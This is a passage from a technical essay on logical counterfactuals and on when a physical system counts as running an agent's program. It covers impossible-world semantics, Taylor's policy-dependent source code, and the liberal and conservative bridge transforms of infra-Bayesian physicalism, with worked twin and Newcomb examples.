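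Demski has since suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic, so they don't have to come from the formula. An agent could then have a definite view of what follows from an option it is certain not to take. He believes such an agent can get both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge right. But the formula no longer constrains what the agent believes about the rejected option, so two agents with the same evidence could disagree about which processes pass the test.

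### The closest impossible world

Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents "counterpossibles". Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses the same word for this problem. On the standard account of counterfactuals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the closest possible worlds where P is true. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, and every conditional that begins with P counts as true. Timothy Williamson is a prominent defender of this result. It may be right about language, but it makes the covariation test useless, because the Tokyo calculator would have been green, and also pink, if the function had output "both".

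Other philosophers add impossible worlds, in which some mathematical falsehood is true but not every statement is. Daniel Nolan's example is that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America wouldn't have cared. This seems true, and it seems false that they would have cared, even though nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass. People evidently have some sense of what would stay the same if mathematics were different.

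A theory of this kind has to say which impossible worlds are closest to ours. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes FDT in these terms, and MacAskill expects the closest world to be one without atoms. The closest world could have atoms, though, because an impossible world doesn't have to contain everything that follows from its one false sum. Even then, the theory could get the wrong answer in other ways.

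Lewis ranked possible worlds mainly by how well they avoid large violations of natural law, and then by how much of history they match exactly. Suppose the agent's function outputs "one box", and we want the closest world in which it outputs "both". If we apply Lewis's standards to impossible worlds, the best candidate is the one in which brains and computers stop following the function. That world breaks no physical law and matches all of history, so the agent's behavior doesn't change and even the agent fails the test. We could require the closest worlds to preserve the link between the function and whatever follows it, but somebody would first have to list the things that follow it, which brings back the circularity objection.

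We may be able to rank the worlds without such a list by calling an impossible world closer if deriving a contradiction from its description takes a longer proof. Suppose the agent and the predictor's program provably agree. If one outputs "both" and the other outputs "one box", a short proof can derive a contradiction. If each outputs "both", the proof may have to work through the whole decision. This ranking puts the world FDT requires closer when the decision takes a lot of calculation and the proof of agreement is short. It doesn't help with the choice between $5 and $10, and like any measure of proof length, it depends on which formal system is used.

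### Doing without impossible suppositions

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) proposes that the agent forget facts about itself until several choices are consistent with what it still knows. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is then 10 − 5p dollars, which is highest when p is zero. Chris_Leong regards playing chicken as a trick for making the agent act as though it had forgotten these facts. But when there are predictors or copies, the method replaces the agent's function with a similar one in "all subjunctively linked processes", so it requires already knowing which processes those are.

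The AI researcher Jessica Taylor goes further and rejects logical counterfactuals altogether, arguing that reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X, yet it remembers feeling able to take action Y. Taylor offers two ways to make sense of this.

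One is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could usefully ask what followed from each option. Once it knows that it took X, every implication that begins with Y is trivially true. On this view, the covariation test is about what someone knows at a particular time. A predictor can pass the test from the viewpoint of an agent that is still deciding, but everything passes from the viewpoint of an onlooker who has already worked out the decision. Whether the predictor runs this agent's algorithm therefore depends on who is asking and when. Taylor regards this relativism as a drawback because it makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choices.

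Her other proposal is policy-dependent source code. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every series of observations. If the robot had taken Y, its policy, and therefore its source code, would have been different, and it would have found that its code was B. This world contains no contradiction, because B outputs Y.

The test would then be what else would be different if the agent had been running different code. A predictor who reads the code would pass, and so would the programmers, because they would have had to write something else. Taylor accepts that the supposition has implications backwards in time. An alien program that independently computes the same function would probably fail, because the aliens could be expected to write the same program even if the programmers on Earth had written a different one. But Yudkowsky and Soares's human and alien calculators, which were supposed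 to covary, are this kind of case.

Demski objected that a world with different code might differ in misleading ways. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. A robot that turned right after the same experience might be most likely to exist in a world where turning right pays $100. If the real robot reasons from that world, it will turn right. Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger, because it involves a perfect maximiser of money that turns right when left pays more. She found it more natural to suppose that the robot isn't a perfect maximiser, but acknowledged that her theory still needed work.

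Another participant suggested changing as little as possible, by replacing the robot's code A with A′, which is identical except that it outputs Y in this one situation. This keeps the rest of the world close to ours, but it doesn't determine what a twin built from the same file would do. If the programmers made the change before they copied the file, the twin also outputs Y and passes the test. If somebody changed only the robot's copy afterwards, the twin still outputs X and fails.

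## A one-program universe in infra-Bayesian physicalism

If we suppose that a robot had different code, we still don't know which other machines would change with it. In November 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that includes this information in the agent's beliefs from the start. The agent has joint beliefs about computations and the physical world, and the theory uses them to determine which computations the world runs.

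Of the formal criteria, infra-Bayesian physicalism's is the closest to the covariation test. In the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told the host, Filan, that the universe runs a computation when the counterfactuals for the computation's different outputs "look differently in the physical world". The agent can be sure that the computation is running if these counterfactuals have nothing in common, but not if they look the same. In between, the size of the overlap gives a probability. The covariation test applies to particular processes, such as the computer in the predictor's office, while Kosoy's criterion applies to the universe as a whole.

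### Beliefs about results and about the world

Γ is the set of possible computational results. Each member of Γ gives an output for every program the agent is considering, so if there are two programs and each returns 0 or 1, Γ has four members. Only one of them is correct. The others are mathematically false, like the claim that 6288 + 1048 = 7337. The theory treats them as entries in a list rather than deriving their logical consequences, and the agent's beliefs determine which physical events go with each entry. Even a program that never stops has an output in every member of Γ, but this causes no problem because the agent will never see evidence about that output.

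Φ is the set of possible physical states. A state can be the whole history of a universe or as little as whether a lamp is on, and each hypothesis has its own Φ. The agent's joint belief, Θ, is about pairs of a result and a state.

Θ is a set of probability distributions over these pairs, with no weights assigned to the distributions, whereas an ordinary joint belief would be a single distribution. The set represents Knightian uncertainty. Suppose every ball in a bag is red or black, and nobody has any idea of the proportions. The set then includes a distribution for every proportion, and the upper probability of drawing red, the highest that any distribution gives it, is 1. An agent with such beliefs chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. The sets in Kosoy and Appel's theory also contain distributions with some probability removed, so that the total is less than 1.

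The agent is uncertain about its own output in the same way. Some distributions in its set assign probability 1 to the output "one box", and others assign probability 1 to "both". To suppose that it outputs "both", the agent keeps only the distributions that give "one box" zero probability. Some distributions always remain, so the agent avoids the division by zero that can occur with ordinary conditional probabilities. The drawback is similar to that of playing chicken with the universe, because the agent has to stay uncertain about its output in this way however well it could predict its own choice.

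### The bridge transform

The bridge transform, written Br, turns the joint belief into a belief about which programs are running. It adds a set α to each pair of a result y and a state x. This set contains the results compatible with the facts about computations that physics "knows", as Kosoy puts it. If every result in α gives a program the same output, the physical world fixes that output and the program is running.

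Let θ be a distribution over triples (y, α, x). It belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Change every y to s(y), throw out the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α. What remains belongs to Θ.

In symbols, the second condition is

pr(χ(s∗θ)) ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ

where s∗ moves the weight from y to s(y), χ throws out the inconsistent triples and pr drops α. In other words, the agent can alter the results of computations as freely as it likes, so long as it keeps the facts that physics knows, and it will always arrive at something that it already considers possible.

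*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that using every possible s "doesn't feel fully principled". A member of Γ lists the outputs of separate programs, and an arbitrary s ignores that structure, which is absent when there is only one program.

### A twin who is usually a copy

Suppose the only program returns 0 or 1. If α is {0} or {1}, the physical world shows what the program returns, so the program is running. If α is {0, 1}, the physical world is compatible with either output, so the program isn't running.

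Let the program be an agent's decision function in the prisoner's dilemma, with 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect". Let Φ contain only the two things her twin might do. The twin is an imperfect copy:

| | Probability if the output is "cooperate" | Probability if the output is "defect" | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Twin cooperates** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Twin defects** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
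| **Total** | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

θ can put a weight of at most 0.2 on the program not running while the twin cooperates. All of this weight survives whether s changes every result to "cooperate" or to "defect", so it has to stay within the agent's limit on a cooperating twin for both outputs. The agent's belief allows at most 0.9 when the output is "cooperate" and 0.2 when it is "defect". By the same reasoning, the weight on the program not running while the twin defects can't exceed 0.1. Some θ reaches both 0.2 and 0.1, so the upper probability that the program isn't running is 0.3.

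Kosoy and Appel prove this for any Φ, in the case where the agent is completely uncertain about the output but knows what to expect physically given each output. Let φ₀ and φ₁ be the two distributions over physical states. Then

upper probability that the program isn't running = 1 − d(φ₀, φ₁)

where d is the total variation distance, half the sum of |φ₀(x) − φ₁(x)| over all states x. For the twin, d is half of 0.7 + 0.7, or 0.7.

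The twin might run the program 70% of the time and follow its output, and otherwise roll a die and cooperate on a four or lower. She would then cooperate with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 if the output is "cooperate", and 0.2 if it is "defect". The probabilities could be the same if she ran the program every time but sometimes pressed the wrong button. They imply only that she runs it at least 70% of the time, which is why the theorem gives an upper probability.

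The agent doesn't need to know which of these is true. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, she would get $900,000 on average if her function output "cooperate" and $201,000 if it output "defect".

When a process can behave in only two ways, d is the absolute value of F₁ − F₀, the difference used earlier to measure how much a nationality-based forecast depends on the agent. An exact opposite gets the same score as an exact copy, so MacAskill's sign-reversing calculator causes no difficulty.

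The score also depends on what Φ includes. If Φ contains only the forecast of a predictor who matches the share of Scots taking one box, d is 0.1. If Φ also contains the choices of the Scots who read the fairy tale, those choices all change with the output, so d rises to 1. A predictor who simulates the agent perfectly one time in ten, and otherwise ignores it, still scores 0.1 even if Φ includes everything in her office. A richer description can therefore distinguish two predictors whose forecasts alone score the same. A machine that runs the program and shows a blank screen scores 0 if Φ contains only the screen, and 1 if Φ also contains the circuits. Kosoy and Appel prove that a richer description keeps every fact about computations that a poorer one contained.

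### A coin toss and some crossed wires

But a poorer description can lose a lot. Kosoy and Appel give an example with one program and one physical bit. On one hypothesis the bit copies the program's output, and on another it is always the opposite. Each hypothesis alone implies that the program is running, because the bit reveals the output.

Now suppose the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely:

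| Program's output | Bit if physics copies | Bit if physics inverts | Chance that the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The bit has the same distribution whatever the program returns, so d is 0 and the upper probability that the program isn't running is 1. The program runs under both hypotheses, but mixing them removes the bit's dependence on the program's output.

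This is right as advice. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent whose output wires are crossed with probability 1/2, and the predictor trusts the printout. Box B then has a 1/2 chance of being full whatever the agent does, so the expected payoff is $501,000 for taking both boxes and $500,000 for taking only box B. But it is a poor answer to whether the predictor's computer runs the agent's program, because the computer runs it whether or not the wires are crossed.

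The dependence comes back if Φ includes the wires. Φ then has four physical states, because the wires can be straight or crossed and the printout can be 0 or 1. Output 0 goes with "straight, 0" and "crossed, 1", while output 1 goes with "straight, 1" and "crossed, 0". The two outputs share no states, so d is 1. Kosoy and Appel therefore give each hypothesis its own set of physical states and apply the transform before mixing, so that the state shows which hypothesis it belongs to.

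If another program controls the wires, the agent could ignore that program, treat its output as part of physics, or treat it as part of mathematics. Kosoy (2021) proved in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that ignoring the program never gives a more informative answer than treating its output as physics, and that treating it as physics never gives a more informative answer than treating it as mathematics and filling in the output afterwards. In the case of the wires, ignoring the other program hides the dependence completely.

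### Why one distribution isn't enough

The bridge transform needs Knightian uncertainty about the program's output, even though an ordinary probability distribution could also represent the agent's ignorance. Suppose the pink calculator in Tokyo is the whole physical world, and the agent gives each output of its program a probability of exactly 1/2. Nothing about the calculator depends on the program, so the program shouldn't count as running.

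Suppose the program isn't running, and choose the s that changes every result to 1. All the weight is kept and moves to output 1, giving it a probability of 1. Its probability under the agent's belief is only 1/2, so the second condition fails unless "not running" gets at most 1/2 of the weight. The upper probability that the program isn't running is therefore 1/2, and with a million equally likely outputs it would be one in a million. So with a single distribution, nearly every program counts as running nearly all the time, whatever the physical world is like. Under complete Knightian uncertainty, the upper probability is 1, as it should be for a pink calculator.

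Certainty has an even stronger effect. If the agent is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, every α contains only results in which 2 + 2 = 4, so the universe counts as running 2 + 2. Kosoy and Appel consider whether this means the theory describes the agent's knowledge instead of the world. They point out that the agent is physical, so any fact it has learned is present in the physical world, in the agent's memory.

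This reply is reasonable if Φ includes the agent, but it doesn't help if Φ contains only the twin's two acts. An agent who became certain that she would cooperate, and dropped every distribution inconsistent with this, would have to conclude that her program is running in a world that consists of her twin pressing a button, whatever the twin's reasons. Proofs raise a similar problem, because everything passes the covariation test once the agent has refuted its other options.

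### Sixty-three eggs

The theory uses "running" very broadly. The universe runs 7 × 9 if anything physical anywhere depends on the answer. For the universe not to run it, nobody can type 7 × 9 into a working calculator, work it out in their head, or lay out 63 eggs in a grid of 7 by 9. The eggs count as running it because they fix the result, even though they don't calculate anything.

So under the theory, the money in box B would also be proof that the universe runs the agent's program, even though the money is an effect of the choice and runs nothing. This doesn't make the money an instance, because the theory implies only that the program is running in a universe that contains the money. That is close to the weaker claim that anything that covaries with an output has an instance somewhere in its history. Even the weaker claim can fail in the ordinary sense of "run", because a predictor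 could find the agent's choice by a short proof without running the program. The transform would still count the whole program as running.

However, the set α handles partial answers better than the covariation test, which was ambiguous for Wei Dai's program that returns only the first bit of an AI's two-bit choice. If that bit is 0 and nothing else in the world depends on the choice, α is {00, 01}, because the physical world has ruled out only 10 and 11. The transform can also represent a machine that shows only whether two programs agree. If each program returns one bit and the machine shows that they agree, α contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so neither program's output is known.

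It matters how broadly the theory defines "running" because the theory also uses the term to define values. Such an agent cares only about which programs are running and what they return. For it, caring about somebody's suffering means caring about whether the universe runs a particular computation. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. By the same definition, it also can't distinguish between a mind and any trace that fully determines that mind's output.

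### Programs that might be running

In the original version of the theory, the agent can be sure that a program is running but "can never be sure that some program is not running", as Kosoy said in the interview, because someone could always describe the world in more detail. For example, there may be something smaller than quantum fields that encodes a great many people. A coarse description can't rule this out, so Br(Θ) always includes the possibility that every program is running.

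The probability that the program is running therefore lies between 0.7 and 1 for the imperfect twin, and between 0 and 1 for the pink calculator. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the same point about versions of an observer. The upper probability that the world contains a given version is always 1, so only the upper probability that it *doesn't* contain that version is informative.

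The original transform therefore can't support the "only if" half of the covariation test. It gives no reason to think that a rock runs the agent's program, but it never rules that out.

It also restricts what the agent can want. The agent judges by the worst case, and an undesirable program might always be running, so nothing the agent does can reduce the worst-case harm from that program. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the agent's losses must obey a monotonicity principle: running more programs never increases the agent's loss. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green one, no outcome can be worse than seeing neither room or better than seeing both.

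For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of the agent can never be bad, however miserable the copy is. More generally, no world can be worse than nothing. Most people disagree, and Kosoy and Appel admit that this is odd. They suggest that people may not be physicalists in the theory's sense, or that the theory may be flawed. Another idea is that nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent that expects an afterlife might rank death above some other outcomes. They also consider simply accepting the principle.

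### The 2025 revision

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a revision, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the principle. Ogren calls the original the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform. The conservative transform starts with the same set of distributions but keeps only those in which the physical world leaves as many results open as possible. It then adds every distribution the agent can reach from these by altering results within α, and all mixtures of the resulting distributions.

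A program now runs only if something in the agent's joint belief requires it to. The pink calculator's world doesn't run the program, and the probability that the twin's world runs it is exactly 0.7, rather than anywhere from 0.7 to 1. An agent can also want a program not to run, since the agent can now believe that the program isn't running.

The beliefs the transform produces still obey some sensible rules. Ogren proves that if the output of a program with only two possible outputs determines whether another program runs, then the first program must be running too. For example, if a predictor starts her simulation only when a coin-flipping program returns 0, something in the world must depend on what that program returns.

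But the conservative transform loses a property that the liberal one has. With the liberal transform, an agent that learns more and narrows its joint belief never gains new possibilities about what is running. Ogren gives a counterexample for the conservative version. There is one program, which returns 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state:

| Joint belief | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
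|---|---|---|
| **Nothing known about the output** | The program may or may not be running | The program isn't running |
| **The output is 1** | The program is running | The program is running |

Under the liberal transform, the agent starts out unsure whether the program is running, and learning the output reduces that uncertainty. Under the conservative transform, learning the output takes the agent from being sure that the program isn't running to being sure that it is. The agent has learned only a mathematical fact, because the physical world has only one state.

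The conservative transform fits the covariation test better, since it treats "no difference" as "not an instance". But it gives the wrong answer if the imperfect twin always runs the program and occasionally presses the wrong button. The true probability that the twin runs the program is then 1, not 0.7. Kosoy thinks that even under the new definition, an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. The new definition lets an agent believe that a rock doesn't run its program, but the agent can't establish this from experience.

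### Where the joint belief comes from

Instead of a list of instances or a graph, the bridge transform needs φ₀ and φ₁, which describe what the physical world would be like if the program returned 0 and if it returned 1. One of these descriptions assumes a mathematical falsehood. If an agent believes that the predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output, the transform will classify a world containing only that forecast as running the agent's program. If the agent believes the forecast wouldn't change, the transform won't. So the circularity objection now applies to the joint belief, and the theory avoids it only if the agent can learn that belief without already knowing which physical systems run which programs.

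When Filan asked about this, Kosoy said the agent should start with a prior that assumes very little. Some hypotheses link a given program to one part of the world, others link it elsewhere, and others contain no links at all. The agent then uses evidence to narrow these down. She recommends a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

An agent whose program returns 1 can never observe what would happen if it returned 0, so it has to rely on simplicity to choose between hypotheses about that case. Suppose the agent has watched a machine give the right answer for a thousand other programs. One hypothesis is that the machine shows whatever a program returns. Another is that the machine does this for every program except the agent's own, for which it would show 1 regardless. Both fit everything the agent will ever see. But if the exception takes 20 more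 bits to describe, and each bit halves the prior weight, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first.

People judge calculators this way too, and it seems a good answer as far as it goes. But it depends on the language chosen to measure simplicity, and on the agent knowing that the thousand earlier answers were right. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the agent has its own computer for this purpose and plans on the assumption that the computer works correctly. It can then find other machines that run the same programs by comparing their answers with its computer's. The agent therefore starts with an incomplete list of instances that includes its own computer.

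Comparison works less well for the agent's own decision function, which is the program that matters most. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a model in which Γ consists only of the agent's possible policies, and it states that "we just postulated the dependence" of physics on the policy. In a more realistic model, Γ would include many calculations about physics, such as a particular digit of some quantity in quantum field theory. The laws of physics would depend directly on those calculations. The link to the agent would follow from a "theory of origin", an account of how physics comes to produce something that runs the agent's code. Nobody has formalised such a theory yet.

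The same proposal requires the agent to rule out some false members of Γ, such as those in which one digit is both 7 and 3. It must rule out enough for the laws of physics to make sense, but not all of them, because then only the truth would remain and every program would count as running. The agent has to keep the connection between its decision function and the physics of its brain while leaving open what the function returns. An agent that relies on a logical inductor has a very similar problem when choosing a time step.

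I think the circularity has moved into the joint belief, but that this is still progress. Two people who disagree about whether a predictor runs the agent's program can ask which of their joint beliefs is simpler and which has predicted other machines better. Sometimes this will give them an answer that the covariation test alone couldn't.

### Whether and where

The transform shows whether a program is running. An agent in Newcomb's problem usually knows already that its own program is running, because it is thinking about the boxes, but it wants to know whether the program is also running in the predictor's office.

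The theory does locate the agent in the sense that it can identify which histories of observations the agent's program runs on. A decision function takes such a history as its input, so each possible history gives a separate computation to look for. In Kosoy's example, an agent wonders whether it will see a red room. It first supposes that it would raise its left hand on seeing red, then that it would raise its right. If a hypothesis predicts a different physical world in each case, it also predicts that the agent will see a red room. A universe can run the program on several histories. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that this happens in quantum experiments, where versions of the agent that observed different results can both be running.

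But the theory doesn't count how many copies have observed the same things. Kosoy told Filan that their number is "not even a well-defined thing". Two servers in separate rooms that run the same AI look like two copies, but the number is less clear if the servers stand side by side, or if there is only one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires. She sees no clear place to stop counting two and start counting one. So 20,000 newspapers that reveal the agent's choice don't add 20,000 instances, and a second simulation that the predictor ignores makes no difference either. But an agent that wants to give each of its copies an hour of pleasure can't use the theory to work out how much that would take.

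One could try to find out where the program runs by letting Φ describe only one place at a time. If Φ describes only the predictor's computer, d is 1, and the program is running there. If Φ describes only the rock, d is 0. But if Φ describes only the inside of box B, and the predictor is perfect, d is also 1, which would mean that the program is running in a stack of banknotes. This is the same objection that describing the whole universe avoided.

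Checking one place at a time can also miss a program. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program, tosses a coin and seals two envelopes. One contains the result of the toss. The other contains the program's output if the coin landed heads, and the opposite if it landed tails. She then destroys the computer and every other trace of what it did. Whatever the program returned, each envelope alone is equally likely to contain either of its two possible messages, so d is 0 for each. Anyone who opens both can work out the output, so d is 1 for the pair. By the transform's standard, the program is running in the pair of envelopes but not in either one alone.
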